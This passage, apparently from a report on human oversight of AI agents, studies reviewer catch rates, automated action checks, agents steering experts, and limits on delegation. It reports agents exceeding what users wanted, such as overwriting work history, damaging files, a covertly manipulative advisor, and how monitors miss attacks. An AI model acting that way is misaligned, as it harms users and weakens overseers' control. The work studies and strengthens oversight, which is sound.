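| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No decision, unless an exception applies | Applies since 2018 |
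| Directive 3000.09 on new weapons | Approving development and fielding | The project stops, unless exempt or waived | Update ordered in June |
| Directive 3000.09 on the use of force | "Appropriate" human judgment | A weapon already activated may carry on | Update ordered in June |
| US-China statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No use | Political statement |
| Singapore's framework | Checkpoints the organisation chooses | The agent waits | Voluntary |

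### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, citing research in which they failed to spot algorithms' mistakes or overrode good advice. The requirement then legitimises the system, because an agency can answer doubts about a faulty algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

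Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This could rule out some systems altogether, which policies that only add an overseer rarely do.

Defenders of mandated oversight accept much of the evidence but think better institutions can fix the problem. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023), Johann Laux proposes treating overseers as fallible too, for example by making them justify their decisions, having them decide in groups and limiting their terms. Defenders can also point out that the AI Act mentions over-reliance and requires competent overseers with real authority, which anticipates part of Green's complaint. Removing the overseer would not improve the algorithm, and someone who can stop a system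 may at least catch an obvious failure.

Green's objection is to oversight that nobody checks, and the defenders have shown only that oversight could work. The objection applies most strongly to rules that require only an ability to intervene, because a company can provide the training and the stop button without its overseers ever catching a mistake. Knowing about a bias also does little to protect against it. Requiring companies to report what share of serious errors their overseers catch would answer much of Green's complaint, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires that figure.

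## How well people review what agents propose

A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that the reviewer stops. An approval gate with a low catch rate mostly adds delay. In August 2026 Anthropic published an unusually direct measurement of catch rate while explaining why its coding agent, Claude Code, would ask people for approval less often. The new default, auto mode, replaces most permission requests with an *automated check*, a separate model or rule that allows or blocks an agent's action before it runs.

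### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check.

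The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the check blocked 937 (89%).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the 116 commands that the check let through would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers should have stopped about 16 of those commands. They stopped 6, so the commands that were hard for the check to catch were apparently hard for people too.

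Testers also got worse during a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who click quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner and may never have been reading closely.

The trial probably understates what a careful owner would catch, because the testers did not know the code and had nothing of their own to lose. But they knew they were being watched, which should have made them more alert than a tired engineer. Each saw a single, obvious kind of error, so the result is weak evidence of whether a manager would notice an unwise supplier contract. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the figures supported a change it wanted to make. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which comments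 on the announcement of the same name, the developer Simon Willison finds it easy to believe that constant requests wear people down. But he points to the 11% of commands that the check would have let through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

A catch rate also needs to be read with a false alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's staff. At the retailer, the same rate would mean 40 harmless actions blocked each day, which is tolerable if the agents can usually find another way to do the task.

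In that earlier test, the check did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to, for example by treating a request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite its history. A human reviewer should add most in these cases, because the person who gave the instruction knows what they meant. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

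### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. But Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently can say no when they have something substantial to read.

About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could not have judged it.

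*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A manager who approves 500 proposals in a row may have stopped reading them, so the retailer should be wary of treating those approvals as a sign that the agent deserves more freedom.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. At a severity of 7 or more, which would include deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval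 at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is consistent with the trial but is weak evidence on its own. Users chose their mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would fall even if it were no safer.

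### Experts who followed a coin flip

A catch rate is hard to define for many reserved decisions because, unlike a dangerous command, they have no right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found another way to measure whether the human was deciding.

In one study, 50 professionals in causal inference (working out what caused what from data) evaluated a farm advisory programme for a fictional cooperative, whose board wanted to know whether to extend or end the programme. Each analyst worked with Claude Code and had to make four analytical choices between two defensible options, such as whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each choice, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

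Analysts agreed with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they later explained their choices, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) that in 38 cases, an analyst had expressed a preference before the agent gave its own. When the agent disagreed, analysts switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent over 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan. The agent argued for changing two of the choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". Analysts who always followed the agent were about as confident in their conclusions (71 out of 100) as those who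 had resisted at least once (73).

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. But the four earlier coin flips had largely settled the recommendation before the analysts reached it. Those four alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Each analytical choice could move the estimated productivity gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was a gain of roughly 3 to 4%.

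Eleven other analysts worked without the agent, and their work was worse. According to 新智元, blind graders found serious errors of method or code in 6 of those 11 analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median analyst took 90 minutes alone and 65 with the agent. These 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed in other ways, and 11 is a small group. Still, the gap is large, and a retailer that banned agents from preparing decisions would probably get slower decisions with more mistakes.

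The agent's arguments were honest and neither option was wrong, so following it wasn't foolish either. But a coin toss decided which side the agent argued, and so decided most of the analysis, which everyone involved, including the analysts, would have attributed to expert judgement. Ordinary agents also have leanings when nobody assigns them a side. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent, when left to choose, picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If fifty companies each hired an analyst who used this agent, they could receive much the same analysis and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

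The study was limited to one task with invented data, and its agent, unlike most, was instructed to argue for a side. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. A manager who has bought garden furniture for 15 years might be less swayed by an agent's forecast.

### Why reviewers miss things

Errors are rare, and that alone makes them hard to catch. Suppose one in 1,000 of the retailer's actions is seriously wrong. The managers can together review 80 actions a day, so if they sampled at random, they would see a serious error about once every 12 or 13 working days. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9% of the time. They would also get almost no feedback, because a missed error looks like any other approval until its effects appear elsewhere.

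Repetition then turns approval into a reflex, a process psychologists call habituation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. In the longer queue, a harmful action may arrive after 300 harmless ones, when the reviewer is tired and expects to click "approve". The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial fits this account. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, lists the same effect as a hypothesis for others to test, so its size outside Anthropic's trial is uncertain.

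The agent also frames the question. KIberblick notes that on 77% of the decisions in the Anthropic study, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that the first figure people see pulls their later estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. An agent supplies the first figure and also gives reasons for it.

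Professional experience protects people less than one would hope from being swayed by a figure they are shown. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as undergraduates' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly attributed their valuations to the property's features and their own judgement.

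AI assistance can make reviewers worse at catching an AI's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people who were checking AI outputs. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports that unaided reviewers caught 36.7% of the errors and assisted reviewers caught 20.6%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 62%. The assistance helped reviewers when the AI was right, which offset the harm when it was wrong, so a manager who tracked only the share of correct decisions would miss the drop in errors caught.

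People are also less likely to admit that they don't know something when they have AI advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes helped only partly. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments exaggerate the harm in ordinary use, but they are still relevant to reviewers, whose job includes catching wrong advice.

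Reviewers' opinions of an agent are not much of a safeguard either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people, some of whom consulted an advisor with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. The advisor shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, yet most people still called it helpful.

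Over time, people may lose the skill they need to review well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave an early account of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and operators who no longer run the plant by hand gradually lose the ability to do so. They also tend to have to take over when conditions are abnormal and demand more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

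Recent evidence is more about learning skills than forgetting them. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomised trial of 52 developers, found that AI assistance lowered comprehension scores, except among developers who used it for explanations and did not hand over the work. The concern for the retailer is its next manager, who may never have personally set a price or handled a refund dispute.

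Reviewers seem to do better when they know the subject. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that produced no visible failure. They resolved 10 of 36 such defects in the first round. Those who rated themselves better at the programming language did better, but experience with AI agents made no difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' errors, attributes the misses to people running the usual tests, feeling confident, and not looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. Someone reviewing a refund agent would make the same mistake by checking that the amount matches the receipt but not whether the photograph came from another customer's claim.

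### Formal and real authority

A reviewer in this position keeps formal authority but has lost much of the real authority, like the lender in the SCHUFA case. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, explains how this happens. In their model, a superior can overrule any proposal. But finding out which proposals are good takes effort, and a superior who hasn't made that effort does best to accept the subordinate's suggestion, as long as their interests are close enough. Real authority therefore moves to whoever has the information. The subordinate gains more of it when the superior is overloaded or decisions are urgent. If a manager learns enough to judge one in ten of an AI agent's proposals and approves the rest, the agent is in effect making the other nine decisions.

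The coin flips allow a rough estimate of how real authority was divided. Suppose the agent's leaning settled a share *s* of the choices, and analysts made the rest without regard to it. They would still agree with the agent on half of the rest by luck, so total agreement would be

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.86,

which gives *s* = 0.72. This matches the 72-point effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated. On this reading, the analysts had formal authority over all four choices and real authority over a little more than a quarter of them.

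Aghion and Tirole thought that a superior benefits from deferring because a subordinate who expects to be followed puts more effort into finding good projects. An AI agent presumably works just as hard whether or not it expects to be followed, so the retailer gains time and perhaps accuracy from deferring, but no extra initiative.

A reviewer's loss of real authority does little harm where the retailer only wanted a second check, as on a software release. But if the retailer had a manager choose the rule for selling scarce heaters because the choice is about fairness, a manager who adopts the agent's rule and its reasons has left that choice to the agent, even though the approval record will look the same as it does for the software release.

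### Remedies

The figures are most encouraging for reviews of plans. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans in a way they don't with single steps, and they see a plan before anyone has spent money or effort on carrying it out. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that people also tend to get better information when approving plans, whereas most permission requests in commercial products show only a one-line command.

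However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, rather than because they caught a mistake, and nobody has planted bad plans to see how many get approved. An agent can also depart from a plan after a manager approves it. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the task. Plan review therefore works best with an automated check on the steps the agent takes. The plan should also list the choices that shaped it. If an agent plans a season's spending on garden furniture, for example, the manager needs to see which past years it compared and how it treated returned goods, because those choices may determine the total.

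Asking fewer questions takes less work, but the trial suggests that it can only help so much. Even early in a session, before testers could get very tired, they approved more than four in five dangerous commands. Cutting the number of requests without changing anything else might have kept the catch rate near 17%. The remaining requests also need to state what the action will change and whether anyone can undo it. For example, a manager can learn almost nothing from "Run price_update.py" but could judge "cut the price of 340 products by 15% until Monday, reversible except for orders already placed".

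Some agents also need less review than others of similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability with each, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, about a quarter less. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference in the managers' workload.

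Another remedy is to have managers record their own view before they see the agent's. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces that made people think first reduced over-reliance on AI, though people liked them less. Marcoccia and colleagues found that advice affected people even when they hadn't requested it, which is a reason to hide the agent's recommendation until the manager has written down a view. This is only a partial defence, because analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent objected. But the record shows when a manager switched, so the manager can later check whether the agent offered a new fact or only a confident argument. Writing down a view takes time, so it makes sense only for the few decisions reserved because they involve values or aims.

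Showing the best case for each option is the remedy with the least evidence behind it. Anthropic's researchers suggest it because their agent influenced people by arguing for one side and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, thinks carefully written standing instructions could make an agent set out its choices and the reasons to choose differently. This is easy to try, but the study did not test it. Shi and colleagues found that a sensible-looking aid can make people worse at catching errors. An agent that prefers one option may also write a weak case for the other, so the retailer would do better to get the opposing case from a different model.

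Planting test errors may keep people alert, but it won't by itself improve a review. It is the only one of these remedies that measures what share of errors people catch. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Anthropic's trial tested each person this way once. People may also look more carefully when errors are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, and participants resolved 51% of the hidden defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. Practice or easier tasks could also explain the improvement.

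The retailer could plant four errors among the 80 proposals that its managers review each day, with a safeguard so that approving one has no effect. If the managers caught 14 of 20 in the first week, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. After four weeks at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 59% to 80%. The retailer should also count wrongly rejected proposals, because managers who expect planted errors may start rejecting good proposals. It should vary the errors, using obvious ones, such as a refund of ten times the purchase price, to test whether managers are paying attention, and subtler ones, such as a plausible order from the wrong supplier, to test whether they know the business.

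The retailer can't use planted errors to test how managers review choices without a right answer, but it can use the coin flip. For a decision such as how to ration heaters, an agent could prepare two honest proposals that favour different rules, and the retailer could pick at random which one the manager sees. If managers agree with the proposal about half the time over a few dozen such decisions, they are making the choices themselves. If they agree nine times in ten, the agent is largely making the choices. The company should tell managers that it runs such tests, but not which decisions it tests.

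## Calculating whether a human review is worth its cost

Once the retailer knows how often its managers catch mistakes, it can work out which reviews are worth doing. The earlier calculation assumed perfect reviews, so the retailer now has to include the errors managers miss and the good actions they refuse.

### The break-even rule

As before, *p* is the chance of an error, *L* the loss from it and *c* the cost of checking, which now includes any delay. If *d* is the reviewer's catch rate, the average review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth doing when

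*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and a review costs $5, which is five minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour. If managers catch 13.6% of errors, as the testers did in Anthropic's trial of dangerous commands, a review pays only when a mistake would cost more than

$5 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136) ≈ $36,800.

Few of the retailer's actions could cost it that much. The same review is worth even less after an automated check. In 1,053 cases, the testers caught only 6 that the check had missed, and replacing *d* with 6/1,053 raises the threshold to $877,500.

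These illustrative inputs come from a single trial and are rather unfavorable to human review. Testers may have spent only seconds on each request, and a manager who took five minutes might catch more. The thresholds are proportional to the cost of a review, so if a glance costs 50 cents, they fall to about $3,700 and $87,750. Whatever the cost, the testers' review was worth about 1/24 as much after the check as without it.

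The error rate matters as much as the cost. If the retailer can pick out a group of actions in which one in 20 is wrong, even the 13.6% review pays for itself when a wrong action would lose more than about $740.

A slower review can also be better value. Suppose a manager spends 20 minutes, at a cost of $20, comparing an order with past orders and the supplier's records, and so catches half the errors that the check misses. In the trial, half would have been 58 commands. The threshold becomes

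$20 ÷ (0.001 × 58/1,053) ≈ $363,000,

which is less than half the figure for the quick review. The manager's time costs four times as much but catches nearly ten times as many errors. Extra minutes don't guarantee this, however. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people's confidence stayed flat across tasks while their success at finding defects varied a lot, so the retailer can't estimate *d* by asking managers how sure they are. It would have to plant errors and measure the catch rate for quick and slow reviews separately.

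Improving the check may be cheaper than either. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave the check more information about the systems it was protecting, and the check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That is a gain of five percentage points, compared with 0.6 from the testers in the trial. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different material and Anthropic had seen some of the attacks. But a better check covers all 10,000 daily actions without taking any of the managers' time.

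Reviewers also refuse some good actions. If *f* is the share of good actions they refuse and *G* is the gain lost each time, a review is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*.

Suppose managers refuse 2% of good actions and lose a $50 gain each time. This adds about $1 to the cost of a review and raises the first threshold from $36,800 to about $44,200. In 10,000 such reviews, managers would stop one or two wrong actions and refuse about 200 good ones. A larger gain from good actions is now a reason to review less, which it would not be if the check were perfect.

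### Attention as a budget

The retailer's managers have four hours a day between them for reviews, enough for 48 five-minute reviews, or under 0.5% of the agents' actions. The break-even rule doesn't account for this limit because it judges each review separately. A review can pass the rule and still take time from another that would prevent a larger loss. The retailer should therefore rank the possible reviews by the loss each would prevent per minute, *p* × *d* × *L* divided by the minutes it takes, and work down the list until the time runs out.

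The figures in this table are invented.

| Action | Number a day | Chance it is wrong | Catch rate | Loss | Minutes | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | 5 | 1 in 100 | 80% | $15,000 | 4 | $30 |
| Order more than $4,000 of stock | 60 | 1 in 50 | 40% | $2,500 | 5 | $4 |
| Close a customer's account | 10 | 1 in 20 | 60% | $500 | 5 | $3 |
| Release software | 4 | 1 in 20 | 2% | $30,000 | 15 | $2 |
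| Pay a routine refund | 8,000 | 1 in 100 | 50% | $38 | 3 | $0.06 |

Reviewing the bank details takes 20 minutes, and the other 220 minutes cover 44 of the 60 large orders. An extra minute would then prevent $4 of losses, so a five-minute review of anything else costs the retailer $20 in losses it could have prevented. Reviewing an account closure prevents $15 of losses on average, which is more than $5 but less than $20. Software releases have the largest possible loss but rank fourth because these managers can't read code. An engineer who caught 40% of the faulty releases in the same 15 minutes would prevent $40 of losses a minute, more than anyone could by reviewing bank details.

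*Minimal Oversight* (2026) similarly recommends concentrating review where it improves quality most, not where the agent is already competent. The benefit varies. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) studied how to divide a limited number of human checks among tasks on which AI makes predictions. Their method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer checks in one comparison, but only 4.5% fewer in another. The retailer should gain more, because its candidates differ several hundredfold in what a minute of review prevents.

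Unnecessary reviews can also make a reviewer miss more dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check all 125 deliberately difficult actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it can't show how quickly real managers would.

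A ranking by value per minute also leaves out what happens while actions wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person and proves that no ranking calculated separately for each agent is always best. Agents may differ in how much other work they have to do while they wait. This hardly matters when all the reviews can wait until the afternoon, but when they are urgent, somebody has to look at the whole queue.

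### Learning when to defer

The ranking is only as good as the estimates of *p* and *d*. Machine-learning researchers have worked on a similar problem since 2018 under the name *learning to defer*. A model decides the cases it is likely to get right and passes the others to a person. In the simplest version, the model gives each answer a confidence score and defers any case whose score falls below a threshold. Other versions also predict where people make mistakes, and defer a case only if a person is likely to do better than the model.

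*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. The best policy is to defer a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the full cost of a review, including the delay it causes for later questions. This is the break-even rule with a perfect reviewer (*d* = 1) and a review cost that depends on how busy the experts are. The confidence score can be simple. For example, the retailer could have an agent work out the same order ten times and count how many answers agree.

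The system then has to learn how often answers at each level of confidence are right, and it learns this only from the cases it defers to experts. Suppose the retailer reviews ten orders on which all of an agent's answers agreed, finds no errors, and stops reviewing that group. If 5% of such orders are wrong, the retailer had a 60% chance of seeing no errors in ten, and without more reviews it can't learn the true error rate. Saketos and colleagues guard against this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which starts at zero and rises only as completed reviews justify it. The system therefore keeps sending cases from groups with little evidence to the experts, unless the queue is too long.

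They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions, and assumed that the experts always know the answer. The retailer can't assume this. If its managers catch 13.6% of errors, a system that learns from their reviews will estimate the agents' error rate at about a seventh of its true value. The retailer would need to correct for the catch rate, or send a small random sample for a much more thorough audit.

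The catch rate can depend on which cases the managers see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that common deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of whatever kind of case was rare in the training data. They also asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into two types. People were less accurate on a type when most of their images were of that type than when the mix was more even, probably because they expected a mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. So if the retailer starts to send its managers only suspicious refunds, it should measure their catch rate again, because the rate for ordinary refunds may no longer apply.

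### Limits as an alternative to review

The retailer can also set a limit in advance and let the agent choose within it, so that no one has to spend time reviewing each action. Economists compare these arrangements using a model that goes back to Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the late 1970s.

In a standard version of the model, the best action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the agent knows it. The principal's loss is the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The agent prefers an action that is too high by a fixed amount, its bias *b*, which is 0.1 here. For the retailer, the action could be the size of an order for a product that will sell anywhere from 0 to 1,000 units. The agent prefers to order 100 units too many, perhaps because its instructions stress avoiding empty shelves.

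| Arrangement | What the retailer orders | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Manager decides without information | Always 500 | 0.083 |
| Manager acts on the agent's report | 150 or 650 | 0.031 at best |
| Agent decides freely | 100 too many | 0.010 |
| Agent decides, up to a cap of 900 | 100 too many, but never over 900 | 0.0087 |

A manager with no information does best by choosing the middle. The average squared error is then 1/12, or 0.083.

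Acting on the agent's report improves this less than one might expect. A manager who knows about the bias will mark down a high figure, and an agent that anticipates this will exaggerate, so precise figures stop being believable. At best, the agent can credibly report whether the best order is above or below 300. The manager then orders the middle of that range, 150 or 650. If the best order is exactly 300, the agent would like 400, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to lie on either side of the line. Within a range of width *w*, the average squared error is *w*²/12, and the best action falls in that range with probability *w*. The total loss is therefore

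(0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12 = 0.031.

If the agent decides freely, every order is 0.1 too high, and the loss is 0.1² = 0.010.

A cap of 900 matters only when the best order is above 800, since the agent would otherwise exceed 900. If the best order is 850, the agent wants 950 and has to settle for 900, which halves the error. If the best order is 950, the agent wants 1,050 and orders 900, which is 50 too few instead of 100 too many. In this top fifth of cases, the average squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.0033, so the total loss is

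0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033 = 0.0087.

The cap works better than approval because it still uses everything the agent knows about most orders, and better than full freedom because it restrains the agent where the bias would push orders highest. But a tighter cap can easily do harm. The loss is back to 0.010 with a cap of 800, and it is 0.015 with a cap of 700.

*Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2012) separates two kinds of loss. With a bias of *b*, the loss of control from full delegation is *b*², while the loss of information from acting on reports is about *b*/3 when the bias is small. Halving the bias therefore cuts the first loss by three-quarters but the second by only about half. This is the idea behind Wouter Dessein's 2002 result that a principal does better to delegate than to rely on reports unless the bias is large compared with the principal's uncertainty.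 Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In the retailer's example, full delegation is better than acting on reports until the bias reaches about 0.29, when the manager would do just as well to decide alone.

These results depend on the agent exaggerating strategically. If an agent honestly reported the order it preferred, a manager who knew that order was always 100 too high could subtract 100 and lose nothing. People are often more honest than the model assumes. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, ran an experiment in which only the worker knew which of three projects was best. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, and distorted information mainly when their interests conflicted. Reports were therefore more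 useful than the simpler versions of the theory predicted. The loss of 0.031 is probably too pessimistic for an agent that reports honestly. But a manager who approves every report unread gets the same 0.010 as under full delegation, and the approval step still adds delay.

Where a law or company policy requires a person to make the final decision, the retailer can still rule out some options beforehand. Kolotilin and colleagues show that this reduces the loss to about 4*b*²/3 when the bias is small, which is close to the loss under full delegation. In the example, a manager might approve only order sizes about 200 units apart. The manager then can't reduce each proposal slightly, so the agent has less reason to inflate it.

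*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the model to AI agents, where a cap could limit spending, tools or permissions. It also considers a principal who is unsure how biased the agent is. The best cap is then, within certain bounds, 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the average is still 0.1, but the best cap falls from 900 units to about 860. The retailer should therefore set tighter limits for a new agent than for a familiar one with the same average bias.

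The best limit also depends on which cases arise. In an example from *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026), the best action is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. Allowing the agent only those two choices removes the loss, while the best single cap still loses 0.005. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the retailer doesn't know how often each level of demand occurs, no fixed limit improves on full delegation in the worst case, as long as the bias is at most 0.5. For instance, a cap of 900 doesn't help with a product that never sells more than 500. It does no harm either, since it never raises the largest error above 100 units.

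It is also optimistic to assume that an AI agent has only a small, steady bias. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers an AI that wants either to help its user or to do harm, and studies how to limit the damage by restricting the AI's information and discretion. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that it can make sense to delegate a particular set of problems to a capable but imperfectly aligned agent, but that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

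### Where the sums fail

The retailer may never know *p* accurately. To be 95% confident that its agents make fewer than one error in 1,000 actions, it would need to review about 3,000 randomly chosen actions and find no errors. At 48 reviews a day, this would take nine weeks, even if the managers worked every day and noticed every mistake. If they caught only 13.6% of mistakes, they would need about 22,000 reviews, which would take 460 days, and the retailer would probably have replaced the agents by then.

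Reviewers may not agree on what counts as an error. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model judge the same 125 actions while playing different reviewers. As a cautious reviewer, it considered 45 actions safe, and as a pragmatic one, 87. Real managers may disagree less, but until the retailer settles such differences, *p* depends on which manager counts the errors.

Comparing a review's cost with the expected loss it prevents can also mislead when one error could destroy the business. Suppose 100 actions a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a business worth $20 million. The expected loss per action is $20, and a review that catches 13.6% of errors prevents only $2.72 of it, so a $5 review isn't worth doing. Yet the business has about a 3.6% chance of failing within a year. Its owners would reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid this, because a business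 that has closed can't make the money back on later actions. The answer also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the review prevents $27.20 and is worth doing. The retailer would do better to make such an error impossible for the agents, for example by giving them access to only a fraction of its cash.

These calculations also assume that errors are independent. When a reviewer and a check tend to miss the same things, the retailer will overestimate what the review adds. If the testers' misses in Anthropic's trial had been unrelated to the check's, the $877,500 threshold would have been about $334,000. When agents tend to make the same errors as each other, the retailer will underestimate what a review adds. Suppose a new returns policy leads the refund agents to make the same $38 mistake 500 times in total in a week. The first case isn't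 worth a manager's time if it's judged as a single refund, but catching it would save $19,000. The retailer should therefore spend more of its review time just after it changes a policy, an instruction or a model, when an error is most likely to be the first of many.

Finally, some losses have no price. Account closures ranked below large orders because the table included only the retailer's loss of $500. A customer who relies on the retailer for medical supplies could lose far more. The retailer could add a figure for the customer's loss, but choosing it would mean deciding how much the customer's interests count, which is the kind of judgement it reserved for a manager. The same is true of rationing heaters in a cold week. The managers should first set aside time for these decisions, including 50 minutes a day for account closures, and then use the ranking to divide the remaining time.

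## Writing the purpose, limits and reporting triggers

The retailer has decided which choices to reserve and how to divide its managers' time, but its agents will carry on as before until somebody turns those decisions into instructions. The agents have to understand some of these instructions, such as what refunds are for, but software must enforce the ones that have to hold even when an agent misreads or ignores them.

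### Two badly worded orders

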